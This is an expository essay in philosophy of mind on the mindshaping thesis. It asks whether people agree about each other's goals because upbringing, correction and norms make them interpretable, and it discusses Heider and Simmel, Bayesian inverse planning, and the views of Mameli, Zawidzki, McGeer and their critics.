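# Mindshaping: whether people agree about each other's goals because they make themselves interpretable

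## Why agreement about other people's goals needs explaining

People deal with one another largely by working out what others are trying to do, and they usually reach the same answer. A woman who raises her hand at a pavement table might be greeting a friend across the street, hailing a taxi or calling the waiter. Her arm goes up in much the same way in each case, yet most people around her will settle on the same interpretation without effort. The usual explanation is that people are good at detecting goals. Defenders of the mindshaping thesis think a large part of the explanation is also that people learn to act in ways others can interpret, and shape one another's minds to keep their behaviour interpretable.

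The agreement needs explaining because the woman's behavior alone does not show what she wants. A raised hand fits a wish for a taxi only if she believes a taxi is near, and a wish to pay only if she believes the waiter can see her. If she has other beliefs, the same gesture fits a different wish, and if she may be muddled or absent-minded, it fits still more. Philosophers call this underdetermination: any finite stretch of behavior fits many combinations of beliefs, desires and degrees of rationality. Watching her for longer rules out some combinations but still leaves more than one. If a taxi stops and she gets in, she probably wanted a taxi, but she may have been waving to a friend and felt too embarrassed to send the driver away. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) starts from a similar case, in which a woman walking down a street pauses, turns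 and runs back the other way. She may be heading for her goal erratically, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand that nobody noticed, such as posting a letter, and be rushing to the next thing.

### Folk psychology and the standard accounts of it

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining, predicting and judging people by ascribing beliefs, desires, intentions and goals to them. A goal attribution is the judgment that a person is acting in order to bring something about. Folk psychology deals mostly in propositional attitudes, which are mental states whose content can be stated in a sentence. For example, a woman who raises her hand in a restaurant may believe that the waiter is looking and want him to bring the bill. Mindreading means working out mental states that a person already has, in order to explain or predict behavior. According to the Stanford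 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997), mindreading is usually understood to require the ability to represent attitudes such as belief and desire, represent their contents, and grasp how they fit together. The same entry reports an argument by the philosopher Peter Carruthers that the belief-desire model is a poor fit for habits, fast skilled performances and many actions that spring from emotion. An observer therefore also has to consider that the woman may have raised her hand without a goal of the expected kind.

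Two accounts of mindreading have dominated the debate. According to theory-theory, people interpret each other by applying general principles about minds, much as scientists use theories to explain things they cannot see. One such principle might be that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want. Some theory-theorists think these principles are innate, others that children build them from evidence, and others that people learn them from their culture, as they learn to read. According to simulation theory, an observer doesn't need these principles. She imagines being in the other person's place, at the table with an empty glass, lets her own decision-making run on that situation without acting on the result, and ascribes the resulting wish to the other person. McGeer (2015), in *Mind-making practices*, treats both accounts as versions of one "standard view", since they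 differ only over the mechanism. On both accounts, the mental states are already there for the observer to find, and observers agree because they share the same theory or the same sort of mind.

Daniel Dennett assumes less about what goes on inside people's heads. Taking what he called the intentional stance toward something means treating it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, then predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants given those beliefs. The method works on a squirrel running from a dog as well as on a diner. For Dennett, beliefs and desires are patterns in behavior, about as real as centers of gravity, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this view makes ascriptions of them irredeemably indeterminate. If he is right, it is hard to explain agreement by detection alone. When two sets of ascriptions would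 predict a person's behavior equally well, no hidden fact makes one of them correct, so observers who all pick the same one cannot have done so by detecting such a fact. Still, the assumption of rationality rules out many silly interpretations, and that may be most of what daily life requires.

### Heider and Simmel's film

The classic demonstration of convergence used a film of moving shapes. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) cut a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc out of cardboard and filmed them, frame by frame, moving in and around a rectangle with a section that opened like a door. The film ran for about two and a half minutes, and three groups of undergraduate women each saw it twice. The 34 women in the first group were asked only to write down what happened. One described triangles and a circle entering and leaving a rectangle, though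 she once called the big triangle "he". The other 33 described living things, nearly always people, though two saw birds. All 33 reported that the triangles fought, that the big one later struggled to get out of the house, and that it chased the other two.

Heider and Simmel told the 36 women in the second group to see the shapes as persons, and gave them ten questions. All but one described the big triangle with words like "aggressive", "mean" or "bully". Thirty-three wrote that the disc went into the house for protection or out of fear, and 34 wrote that the big triangle broke the house because it was angry at the others' escape. The women agreed less about what caused the fight. Half explained it as a quarrel between two men over a woman, eleven attributed it to the big triangle's character, and one saw the big triangle as a mother angry that her two children had come home late.

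Some of this uniformity must have come from the questions. A viewer who reads "Why did the two triangles fight?" learns that they fought. But the first group had no such help and reported the same fight, so leading questions cannot be the whole explanation. The third group, 44 women, saw the film backwards and answered four of the questions. All but two again described human actions, but their stories varied widely: a man struggles with Fate, an executioner fails to kill a prisoner, a husband and wife argue over a child. In one scene of the forward film, the big triangle travels round the house behind the other two shapes, and almost everyone saw a chase. When the film runs backwards, the small shapes travel behind the big one. Four viewers saw them chasing it and five saw it leading them, including one who described it as showing a house to prospective tenants. Heider and Simmel wrote, "We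 cannot read off the motivation from the movements themselves". How viewers interpreted the scene depended on how they had interpreted the rest of the film.

Later work supports the main finding but lowers the estimate of how closely people agree. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* reports a test of 32 new films on 66 viewers, who again saw social meaning without prompting, though how much they saw varied between viewers and between films. Marañes, Gutierrez and Serrano (2024), in *Revisiting the Heider and Simmel experiment for social meaning attribution*, recreated the original film and showed it on a screen or in a virtual reality headset. Without prompting, viewers mentioned about 40 percent of 20 key events. When the researchers then asked them to imagine the shapes as people, their answers about the plot scored about half the available marks. Older studies may also have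 overstated the agreement. Varrier, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Shared and Individual Tuning Curves for Social Perception*, point out that experimenters usually made their animations by hand to be obviously social or obviously not, which leaves little room for viewers to differ. They generated theirs by computer and varied in seven steps how directly one dot pursued another. Viewers generally saw more chasing as the pursuit became more direct, but the ratings rose in a different pattern for each viewer, and these individual patterns persisted when the same people were tested again about two months later.

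Another reason for care in using the film as evidence is that triangles have no goals, so the viewers who agreed about the big triangle's goal can't have detected one. At most they detected what Heider and Simmel meant to portray. *No evidence that monkeys attribute mental states to animated shapes* notes that the interactions in such films follow human social behavior, including mockery and seduction, and may mean little to another species. Viewers may have agreed because they are good at recognizing goals, or because the film-makers knew how a human audience would interpret a sudden approach and a retreat into a corner.

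### Bayes' rule and the need for shared priors

Inverse planning is a precise account of how an observer might get from an action to a goal. Planning runs from a goal to the actions that would achieve it. Inverse planning runs the other way, by asking which goals would make the observed action a sensible choice. Baker and colleagues express it with Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

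P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The term on the left is the probability of the goal given the action, which is what the observer wants to know. It is proportional to the likelihood times the prior. The likelihood, P(action | goal), is the probability that someone with that goal would act that way. The prior, P(goal), is the probability of the goal before the observer sees the action. Baker and colleagues also make every term depend on the surroundings, such as walls in the way. They compute the likelihood by assuming that the agent plans well but imperfectly. Each step carries a penalty, and routes to the goal with a lower total penalty are more probable. A single number sets how strictly the agent keeps to the best route.

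In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through a simple maze toward one of three marked goals, and rated how likely each goal was when the dot paused. Two of the goals, A and B, lay in the upper and lower right corners, beyond a wall. When the wall was solid, the dot's path around it was essentially the shortest one to both goals, and people gave A and B similar ratings. Once the dot took a step past the wall toward A or B, people favored that goal. When the wall had a gap and the dot went around anyway, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, apparently because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. The best version of the model allowed the agent to change its goal now and then, and its predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.97. A crude rule that considers only the dot's latest move did almost as well, at 0.96. The rule did much worse in a third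 experiment, in which 23 people predicted new routes from old ones. An extended version of it reached a correlation of only 0.54, compared with 0.96 for a model that allowed for stops along the way.

The raised hand shows what the prior does. Suppose that only two goals are in play, hailing a taxi and greeting a friend. Writing Bayes' rule for each and dividing one by the other gives

P(taxi | hand) / P(friend | hand) = [P(hand | taxi) / P(hand | friend)] × [P(taxi) / P(friend)]

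If people are as likely to raise a hand for a friend as for a taxi, the first bracket equals 1 and the observer's belief doesn't change. Suppose Ana starts out 80 percent sure that the woman wants a taxi, and Ben 30 percent sure. After the hand goes up, both are exactly as sure as before, so Ana says taxi and Ben says friend, and neither has made a mistake in reasoning. They will give the same answer only if their priors favor the same goal, and they will be equally confident only if their priors are equal.

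Better evidence can bring people with different priors into agreement, but only when the possible goals predict different behavior. Suppose a taxi stops and the woman reaches for the door, which is 18 times as probable if she wanted a taxi as if she was greeting a friend. Ana's confidence that she wanted a taxi rises to about 99 percent and Ben's to about 89, so they now agree. But some rivals to the obvious goal never predict different behavior. Baker and colleagues note that an infinite number of goals can explain any behavior, and that a complicated goal can always fit better than a simple one. A man who strays a little from his route home may be walking carelessly, or he may have wanted to pass each of the exact spots he passed, in that order, which fits his path perfectly. Nobody takes the second explanation seriously, because the prior gives elaborate goals a low probability. People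 in the third experiment did infer a stop along the way when the detour was long, or when the dot made it from several starting points. They seem to have had a similar sense of how large a detour justifies inferring an extra goal.

Besides similar priors, observers need roughly the same likelihoods, that is, similar expectations about how someone who wants a taxi behaves in that city. They must also consider much the same list of candidate goals. The maze experiments gave participants this list by marking the goals with capital letters and telling them that they were watching intelligent aliens, each heading for a goal. Goals on a street aren't labelled, and some philosophers argue that an unaided mindreader could never search all the possibilities there. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, describe people as drawing quick inferences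 from a few observations and a large base of background knowledge. Inverse planning is a good account of how to combine the two, but it doesn't explain why different people have such similar background knowledge, or why that knowledge is so often right about the person in front of them.

### Detection and shaping

One explanation is that people share reliable ways of detecting goals, and that their priors match because they are alike and have learned about the same world. They have similar bodies and needs, they live among the same kinds of obstacles, and efficient movement toward a thing is good evidence of wanting it. In the cross-cultural study *Accurate judgments of intention from motion cues alone*, Barrett, Todd and colleagues (2005) call whole-body motion a reliable and easily perceived source of information about intentions. Six-month-olds already treat simple human movements as aimed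 at goals, according to research that Baker and colleagues review, and when the surroundings change, infants expect an agent to take the most efficient new route to the same goal. They are unlikely to have learned many social conventions by that age.

The other explanation is that upbringing, correction and habit have made people alike and easy to interpret. McGeer calls this "mind-making" and contrasts it with "mind-detecting". Diners learn as children to raise a hand for the waiter rather than whistle or tug at his sleeve, and they keep doing so and expect it of others. An observer who assumes that a raised hand in a restaurant is meant for the waiter is therefore nearly always right. In Bayesian terms, shaping makes a simple shared prior accurate by changing people's goals and the actions they choose to pursue them, whereas detection leaves both unchanged.

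Both explanations can be true, even of a single gesture. The waiter who walks over has detected a goal, and he did it at a glance because his customers follow a custom. But people also understand the fleeing squirrel, though nobody taught it to make its goal clear. The dispute is over how much each process contributes, and whether people could detect much about each other's goals without shaping. Encounters between people who learned different customs are especially relevant, because a general skill at detecting goals should carry over to such encounters, while agreement that comes from shared training should not.

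## What mindshaping means

"Mindshaping" has several meanings. Mameli coined the word in *Mindreading, Mindshaping, and Evolution* (2001) for the effects that a belief about someone's mind can have on that mind. The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki applied it in *Mindshaping* (2013) to a family of mechanisms, some of which humans share with other animals. Victoria McGeer had already described folk psychology as a practice of forming and correcting minds, and philosophers now treat her account as a version of the same idea. The three accounts overlap, but each counts some things as mindshaping that another leaves out.

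### Mameli: beliefs that change the person they are about

Mameli started from the expectancy effect, in which one person's belief about another changes that other person. Peters (2018), in *The complementarity of mindshaping and mindreading*, gives the simple example of Tom, who wrongly believes that Jane is angry with him. He treats her with hostility, which makes her angry and his belief true. Mameli's own examples work more slowly. Huebner (2013), in a review of Zawidzki's *Mindshaping*, describes one in which adults expect girls to have certain feelings and interests, so they keep them away from toys designed for boys. As a result, the girls have different experiences, come to see themselves differently, and often behave as the adults expected.

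Tanesini's *Mindshaping and intellectual virtues* retells another of Mameli's examples, in which an early human mother takes her babies' nonsense sounds for attempts to talk to her and hurries over whenever she hears one. The babies learn that a sound brings their mother and begin to use it as a call. They go on to speak earlier and better than other children and raise their own children the same way, and neighbors who notice the results may copy the method. The mother was wrong about the first sounds, but her mistake gave the babies the intention she had attributed to them. In this version, shaping begins with an attempt at mindreading, though often a bad one, because the mother had to take the babble for an attempt to communicate before her belief could affect anyone.

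Tanesini attributes to Mameli an even broader usage, in which mindshaping is any activity that leads a person to change their attitudes, emotions, values or settled dispositions. An insult that angers someone would count, and so would most conversation. Mindshaping in this sense is clearly everywhere, but that would do little to explain why observers agree.

### Zawidzki: a mind, a model and a mechanism

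Peters reports that Zawidzki defines mindshaping in terms of a target mind, a model, and a mechanism whose function is to make the target match the model. Mindshaping happens whenever the mechanism performs that function. When a child learns to tie her shoelaces by copying her grandmother, the target is the child's mind, the model is the grandmother's way of tying, and the mechanism is the human capacity for imitation.

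A mechanism's "function" here is the effect that explains why selection preserved it. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Imitation counts as mindshaping if humans have it because it makes learners resemble their models. An insult doesn't count, since it changes the victim's mind without making it match anything. Tom's hostility toward Jane did make her match his belief, but it probably doesn't count either, since hostility is unlikely to exist because it makes suspicions come true.

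Goodrich, in another review of *Mindshaping*, lists what Zawidzki considers distinctive about human mindshaping. People have many ways of making minds match models, in families, institutions and communities. They also find the matching rewarding in itself, and they leave some of the shaping to teachers and others. The model can be fictional or idealized, so a child can try to be like a girl in a story. The main methods are imitation, teaching, enforcing norms, and telling stories about oneself and then trying to live up to them. Other primates also police their hierarchies and their local rules about feeding, grooming and mating, but Zawidzki regards this as shaping behavior rather than minds. Huebner sees more continuity, because much of the shaping in human societies also relies on simple rewards and punishments.

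The definition doesn't mention interpretation, but Zawidzki separately claims that human mindshaping is for making people similar enough to predict one another. In his 2026 lecture *What Is Mindshaping?*, he argues that interpreters can ignore most of the thoughts that would fit someone's behavior, because the people around them have learned to find the same facts relevant and prefer the same outcomes. The shaping begins at birth and continues for life, as adults adjust their behavior to fit roles that their community knows how to interpret.

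### McGeer: learning to play chess

McGeer's "regulative view" treats folk psychology as primarily a practice of forming and correcting minds by shared norms, and only secondarily as a way of detecting mental states. She compares it to learning chess. Someone can tell a beginner what counts as a legal move and what counts as winning, but playing well takes practice and a lot of correction from other players. The beginner has to learn to spot patterns, imagine positions and expect replies, until she thinks and moves as the game requires. Players who know all the rules can still differ greatly in this know-how.

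As her skill grows, she starts to understand what other players are doing. She starts to see a knight's move toward the edge of the board as an attack on her queen. McGeer says that this understanding is direct, since a skilled player usually sees the threat without conscious reasoning. It is also reciprocal, because the training that lets her read her opponents also leads her to play moves they know how to interpret. But it is fragile. If either player stops following the rules and strategies of chess, both will have trouble understanding what the other is doing.

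Suppose a chess player's opponent slides a rook diagonally across the board. The player tells him that rooks don't move like that, whereas an observer who only wanted to predict him would look for a new theory of how he moves his rooks. According to McGeer, players who meet an unintelligible move assume that one of them has departed from their shared practice and needs correcting, and then they negotiate over which one. It may be the player who objected, such as a beginner who has never seen castling, in which the king and a rook move in a single turn. Either way, the players end up following the same rules and can understand each other's moves again.

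The comparison has limits. Chess supplies the players' main goal, winning, whereas in daily life people often have to find out what someone wants. Good players also hide their plans. A move that follows the rules is intelligible as a chess move, and an opponent who knows the usual strategies can narrow down the plans behind it, but a player can choose among those plans to keep her opponent guessing.

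Three kinds of norm form the core of folk psychology. Evidential norms govern what it is appropriate to believe, given the evidence, including what other people say. Evaluative norms govern what it is appropriate to want, given one's needs, the chance that they will change, and one's dependence on others. Executive norms govern what it is appropriate to prefer and do, given one's beliefs and desires. A man who sees heavy rain outside should believe that it is raining, want to stay dry, and take his umbrella. If he says that the weather is lovely, or that he hopes to catch pneumonia, or that he wants to stay dry and then leaves the umbrella behind, his wife will ask what he is thinking. She is unlikely to start by building a new theory of his mind. McGeer holds that when members of their own community behave in puzzling ways, people usually demand an explanation or an excuse and, if it seems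 inadequate, demand that the person do better in future.

Cultures add many norms. Eye contact can express respect, aggression, honesty or sexual interest, depending on who is looking at whom and for how long. McGeer writes that in Japan, holding someone's gaze is rude or aggressive, especially if that person has higher status, and quick glances convey respect. A Westerner may see the same glances as shifty. People who grew up with the custom feel that the glances express respect naturally, much as any practiced skill comes to feel natural.

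The fleeing squirrel seems to be a problem for this account, since it has had no such training. McGeer accepts that any animal that can adapt its behavior well enough to survive must roughly comply with the core norms, forming beliefs that suit its evidence and acting on them to meet its needs. But the squirrel complies blindly, whereas people can also put the norms into words, argue about what they require, and regulate themselves accordingly. For McGeer, a value is a desire that a person thinks she ought to have and tries to live by, even when her other desires are stronger. McGeer thinks training transforms a natural tendency toward rational behavior, so her view allows that some detection of goals doesn't depend on training.

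### Older relatives of the idea

Much of this idea predates the term "mindshaping." The philosopher W. V. Quine compared people who grow up with the same language to bushes trimmed into identical elephants, whose twigs and branches differ inside. Cognition and Culture's *Could mindshaping be the bedrock of human social cognition?* uses the image to raise a difficulty for Zawidzki. Quine was inclined to think of beliefs and desires as dispositions to behave, so for him shaping behavior was enough, but anyone who thinks minds are more than that has to explain how shaping reaches beyond behavior. The sociologist Erving Goffman, whom Zawidzki names as a forerunner, described everyday life as a kind of performance in which people manage the impression they make. These performers may be sincere or not, so his account covers both people who show their goals and people who fake them. Adam Morton's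 *The Importance of Being Understood* (2003) connects understanding other people with the need to cooperate with them, and *The Folk Psychological Spiral* cites Morton on the shortcuts social partners use to settle on actions that fit together. J. David Velleman applied a similar idea to how people relate to themselves. On his view, people want their own actions to make sense to them, so they tend to do what fits their picture of who they are.

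### Four processes, and which of them change the goal

All these accounts draw on four processes that make people easier to interpret: upbringing, correction by others, self-regulation, and signaling. Only some of these processes change a person's goals.

Upbringing gives people many of their goals and their usual ways of pursuing them. It often makes people alike, but it can also make them different in ways that others expect. In one of Tanesini's examples, parents expect their first child to take over the family business and the second to follow his brother's lead, and treat them accordingly. The children develop different skills and habits, and the second may never think of himself as a follower. Neighbors who know the custom will still find both easy to interpret, because each wants roughly what the neighbors would guess.

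Other people's corrections can change how someone pursues a goal or change the goal itself, depending on the lapse. Suppose a diner snaps his fingers at the waiter to ask for the bill, gets a sharp look from his companion, and raises a hand instead. He still wants the bill, and she has changed only how he asks for it, which makes his goal easier to recognize. But if she tells him that it is rude to ask for the bill while others are still eating, and he decides to wait, she has changed his goal, at least for the next half hour.

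People also regulate themselves before anyone complains. In George Washington University's *Mind Games*, Zawidzki suggests that people's real skill may be making themselves easier to predict. De Bruin (2016), in *First-person Folk Psychology*, describes a smoker who has decided to quit but finds the habit too strong. The smoker's partner suggests asking friends and family not to hand over any cigarettes. They then expect the smoker not to smoke, which gives the smoker another reason not to. The smoker's goal has changed, since the smoker now acts to avoid smoking, although the craving may last for years. In other cases, self-regulation doesn't change the goal. A shopper who puts things in a basket rather than her coat pocket wants to buy them either way, but she chooses the basket so that nobody will think she is stealing.

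Signaling changes an action so that it reveals a goal the person already has. The woman at the pavement table wanted the bill before she lifted her arm higher to catch the waiter's eye. Her signal changes what the waiter believes but not her own goal, so strictly speaking she hasn't shaped her own mind. Philosophers often discuss signaling under the heading of mindshaping anyway. *The Routledge Handbook of Mindshaping* (Zawidzki and Tison, 2025) has chapters on belief signaling and strategic signaling, as well as on pretend play, psychotherapy and conflict among animals.

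The difference affects what an experiment can prove. If observers recognize a goal because the person signaled it, they have still detected a goal that already existed, and the standard view is compatible with people helping their observers. Evidence of signaling therefore gives little support to the idea that people come to have the goals others expect of them. To support that idea, an experiment has to show that the goal itself changed.

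### Hard cases

Young rats learn which foods to favor from odors on their mother's mouth. Peters mentions this as a case that fits Zawidzki's general definition. The target is the pup's mind, the model is what the mother eats, and the mechanism is a way of learning that evolution presumably preserved because it steers pups toward safe food. The learning changes what the pup wants, but it isn't an expectancy effect, because the mother ascribes no mental state to the pup. It also doesn't involve McGeer's norms, because the pup doesn't regulate itself by any standard it could recognize. The learning doesn't depend on one rat interpreting another, yet a biologist who knew what the mother ate could predict the pup's choices. Shaping can therefore make an animal easier to interpret even when it involves no interpreter.

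A driver who keeps to her lane is easy to predict, and other drivers rely on that at high speed. Her training has given her a standing goal of staying between the lines, and if she drifts, someone sounds a horn. This fits McGeer's account well, since the other driver first tries to correct her rather than revise his expectations about how cars move. Yet keeping to a lane doesn't change or reveal her destination. Other drivers can coordinate with her without knowing whether she is going to work or to the airport. When she wants them to know that she intends to turn, she uses a signal, her indicator. Mindshaping can therefore help people coordinate without producing any agreement about one another's larger goals.

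People can be easy to interpret, and observers can agree about their goals, without the interpretation being true. Suppose a detective stands at a bus stop and studies the timetable while he watches the house across the road. Everyone who passes thinks he is waiting for a bus, because he regulates his behavior to fit shared norms and gives the usual signals, but he has no intention of catching one. His deception depends on other people's honesty, since it would stop working if most people at bus stops were watching houses.

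People who act as if they have a belief or goal sometimes come to have it. Peters imagines a girl named Sue whose devout father wrongly assumes that she believes in God. She acts as if she does to please him, and eventually she comes to believe. In another of his examples, Will loves making cabinets and assumes, because he would like it to be true, that his teenage son Ron wants the same career. He gives Ron a hand plane and a chisel for his birthdays, shows him how to use them and praises his efforts. Ron enjoys the attention, practices to keep it, and gradually comes to want the career his father assumed he wanted.

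Ron's case is mindshaping in Mameli's sense, and it changes his goal. Whether it meets Zawidzki's definition depends on which mechanism caused the change. A readiness to learn from an attentive parent may well have evolved because it makes children resemble their elders, but Will's wishful thinking probably has no such function. McGeer's norms apply only if Will starts telling Ron that a boy with his gifts ought to want this. By the end, a neighbor who says that Ron wants to be a cabinetmaker is right, and may have detected the goal just by watching him, although Ron has it because of shaping.

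### How strong the thesis is

Hardly anyone denies that people shape one another's minds. Westfall, in *Mindshaping and Constructing Kinds*, calls mindshaping a "big tent" whose theses run from the uncontroversial to the radical, and observes that writing the chapter was itself an attempt to change what readers think. To sort out the disagreement, Peters separates four claims about what people are doing when they ascribe beliefs, desires and other propositional attitudes:

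1. Only shaping: ascriptions serve to shape minds, and do not involve reading them.
2. Mainly shaping: ascriptions are primarily for shaping minds, but sometimes also involve reading them.
3. Both equally: ascriptions are for shaping and reading alike.
4. Mainly reading: ascriptions are primarily for reading minds, but sometimes also involve shaping them.

Peters doesn't attribute "only shaping" to anyone. He places McGeer and Zawidzki at "mainly shaping" and defends "both equally" himself. Supporters of theory-theory and simulation theory typically belong at "mainly reading", since they grant that an ascription sometimes changes the person it is about. Mameli is harder to place, but he is closer to Peters than to Zawidzki. He traces expectancy effects to people's disposition to read minds, and Cognition and Culture describes him as interested in how shaping and reading affect each other.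 Tanesini argues that the practice of calling people brave or closed-minded persists largely because it shapes character, but she leaves open whether it could work without mindreading.

"Mainly" can refer to how often people do something or to why the ability exists. McGeer claims that people who ascribe mental states are very often molding behavior and not explaining or predicting it at all. Zawidzki is more concerned with function, and holds that the ability to ascribe attitudes evolved and persists because it shapes minds. Peters notes that an ability that evolved for shaping minds might now be used mostly for reading them, so one claim could be true and the other false.

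McGeer and Zawidzki also accept what Peters calls the primacy thesis, which says that mindreading is derived from mindshaping and works only because of it. The thesis goes further than "mainly shaping", since people could use ascriptions mostly to shape one another and still have an independent ability to read minds. Peters rejects it, arguing that effective shaping depends just as much on mindreading. Tanesini points out that its defenders need to show that shaping came first and could exist without mindreading. Mameli's example of the mother fits their view poorly, because she had to take a babble for a call before she could turn it into one.

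## The argument that reading minds depends on shaping them

Zawidzki's main reason for putting shaping first is that reading minds would otherwise be too hard. A waiter has only a moment to decide what a raised hand means, and he may never have seen the customer before. If she could have any beliefs and desires whatever, he would have far too many possibilities to consider. The argument has five steps:

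1. A belief or desire affects behavior only in combination with a person's other beliefs and desires.
2. So any finite stretch of behavior fits indefinitely many sets of beliefs and desires.
3. So if people's minds varied freely, nobody could work out another person's beliefs and desires quickly and accurately.
4. People do work them out quickly and accurately.
5. So something must already have made their minds alike, and that something is mindshaping.

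Zawidzki applies the argument to propositional attitudes, but not to every goal. As Huebner explains, Zawidzki accepts that an observer can often recognize a simple goal just by assuming that others take the most efficient route to what they want.

### Why beliefs and desires come in networks

Philosophers call the first premise holism. Zawidzki (2011) illustrates it with two people who both believe that someone is offering them ice cream. One accepts, and the other refuses because he also believes he is lactose intolerant. Background beliefs also affect what people conclude from evidence. Most people who see a picture of an astronaut planting a flag on the moon conclude that people have been there, but a conspiracy theorist may conclude only that Hollywood can build a realistic set.

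Pierre Jacob, who examines the argument in his essay for Cognition and Culture, compares this with a familiar point about science. A scientist needs extra assumptions, such as that her instruments work, to derive a prediction from a hypothesis. If the prediction fails, she can give up one of those assumptions and keep the hypothesis. Interpreters have the same freedom. If a woman waves at a taxi but doesn't get in when it stops, an observer can still think she wanted a taxi, as long as he assumes she has ordered a different one.

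It also matters how people think of the things their beliefs are about. Sally may believe that Cicero was tall without believing that Tully was, because she doesn't know that both names refer to the same Roman. Zawidzki counts people as full mindreaders only if they understand this, which gives them more possibilities to consider. Jacob calls this a strong stipulation, though many philosophers and psychologists accept it. The requirement makes the argument easier to defend but narrows its conclusion, since people might also read minds in a simpler way.

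An observer who simulates another person uses her own network of beliefs and desires instead of constructing one. As Huebner points out, this works only if the other person's network is enough like hers. If she digests milk easily and imagines being offered ice cream, she will wrongly predict that the lactose-intolerant man will say yes. Simulation therefore relies on the likeness that Zawidzki wants to explain.

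### Whether an observer has to rule out the alternatives

Jacob accepts most of this but disputes the third premise, that people couldn't read minds that varied freely. He uses the false-belief task, a standard test of whether children understand that someone can be wrong. In one version, a puppet called Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, another puppet, Anne, moves it to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks a child where Sally will look for it. The expected answer is the basket, where Sally falsely believes it is. Children reliably give this answer only from about the age of four, and younger ones usually choose the box.

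Zawidzki points out that the story doesn't rule out other answers. Someone may have told Sally about the move, or she may know she is in an experiment and be playing along. He concludes that a proper test of whether children understand belief would require them to hesitate, and perhaps to look for more evidence.

Jacob thinks this standard is too demanding for mindreaders. He borrows the philosopher Tyler Burge's idea that people can be entitled to a belief without having reasons they could give for it. If someone's eyes are reliable, she is entitled to believe that the cup she sees on a table is there, even if she has never wondered whether her eyes are reliable. In the same way, a child can be entitled to believe that Sally will look in the basket, even if the child never considers that somebody might have told Sally the object was moved. Even scientists only have to rule out the serious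 rivals to a hypothesis, and don't have to refute a skeptic who doubts everything.

Zawidzki can reply that this sort of entitlement depends on reliability, which is what he set out to explain. The reply works better for auctions than for Sally's case. A raised hand at an auction usually means a bid only because bidders have learned the custom. But people, like many animals, look for things where they left them because that is how memory works. A child could be right about most people in Sally's position even if nobody had shaped their minds.

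Custom may still play a part in the experiment. Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026), in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination*, discuss a version in which a boy, Maxi, leaves his chocolate in a blue cupboard and his mother moves it to a green one. Maxi could reasonably look in the green cupboard if he knew that she liked to keep food there. He could also believe that the chocolate is in the blue cupboard every day except Thursdays. They argue that most people agree about Maxi because the story is carefully written to leave one sensible answer and its audience knows how to interpret such stories. In ordinary life nobody selects the evidence in this way, which is one reason they treat mindreading as a way of coordinating with other interpreters.

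Peters also attacks the third premise, arguing that observers have other ways to narrow the search, such as stereotypes. If a teenager in school uniform runs toward a bus at eight in the morning, an onlooker can guess what he wants without considering much else. Stereotypes can be unfair or wrong, but Peters cites reviews by the psychologist Lee Jussim, who found that many of them are accurate. Jussim thinks this is mostly because people notice base rates (how common something already is in a group), and only rarely because the stereotype makes itself true. Peters adds that people may come equipped with automatic biases that limit from the start what they infer about others. He doesn't try to prove that this solves the whole problem. Zawidzki had claimed that the problem would be intractable without shaping, so a plausible alternative is enough to put that claim in doubt.

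The best reply is that shaping can also produce base rates. Teenagers run for the bus because their parents and teachers insist that they get to school on time, not because onlookers expect them to run. Jussim was asking whether observers' expectations are self-fulfilling, but a stereotype can also be accurate because other people's shaping produced the pattern it describes. Some base rates don't depend on shaping, though. Old people tend to look for somewhere to sit after a long walk without having been taught to want a rest.

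### How hard the computation is

Computer scientists call a problem intractable when the time needed to solve it grows extremely fast as the problem gets larger. *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable* (Zeppi and Blokpoel, 2017) compares a method whose running time grows with the square of the number of items to one whose running time doubles with each added item. With 20 items, the first takes 4 milliseconds and the second about 10 seconds. With 50, the first takes 25 milliseconds and the second more than 350 years.

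They then apply this to inverse planning, the Bayesian model of how observers infer goals from actions. Blokpoel and others had proved in 2013 that the model is intractable in its general form, which gives the third premise some mathematical support. A problem that is intractable in general can become tractable if certain quantities stay small, and shaping might keep them small. Zeppi and Blokpoel consider five such quantities:

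| Quantity | How shaping might keep it small |
|---|---|
| Actions the observer sees | Rituals may consist of a few fixed actions |
| Actions available at each moment | Imitation, teaching and norms may pass on a limited repertoire |
| Goals a person pursues at once | Habits and customs may simplify what people try to do |
| Candidates for each goal | No known process |
| Probability that the best guess is wrong | Shared customs may make behavior less ambiguous |

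Inference becomes tractable if there are few candidates for each goal and either people pursue few goals at once or the best guess is very probably right. Limiting the actions isn't enough, even combined with limiting either the number of goals or the number of candidates. Both numbers matter for an observer who checks every combination. Three goals with a thousand candidates each give a billion combinations, and thirty goals with two candidates each give about as many. Three goals with five candidates each give only 125.

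Every tractable case that Zeppi and Blokpoel found requires there to be few candidates for each goal, and they know of no form of mindshaping that ensures this. Making people alike doesn't ensure it, because if everyone in a town had the same million possible goals, an observer would still have a million to consider. Zawidzki concludes that shaping makes people alike, so even if the rest of the argument is sound, likeness alone can't make mindreading tractable.

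Perhaps shaping limits the candidate goals by tying them to places and roles. Kristin Andrews, in *The Folk Psychological Spiral*, describes a grocery store, where people may take a cart, take a basket or just look around, but may not sing an aria or knock over a display of canned tomatoes. An observer who knows these norms can ignore most of the things a person might want to do. In his 2026 lecture, Zawidzki seems to have something like this in mind when he describes people as regulating themselves to fit familiar roles. But the observer still has to know which norms apply, and Zeppi and Blokpoel warn that picking out the relevant goals from all the possible ones is itself a notoriously hard problem. The norms also don't determine which groceries a shopper will buy, as Andrews notes.

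An observer could also settle for a good guess. She might consider only the first few goals that come to mind, weigh them using Bayes' rule, and choose the best. That would be fast no matter how many goals were possible. Zeppi and Blokpoel reply that approximation doesn't guarantee tractability, because finding an answer that is reliably close to the best one can be just as hard as finding the best one. A quick guess can still be accurate, but only if the few goals she considers usually include the right one.

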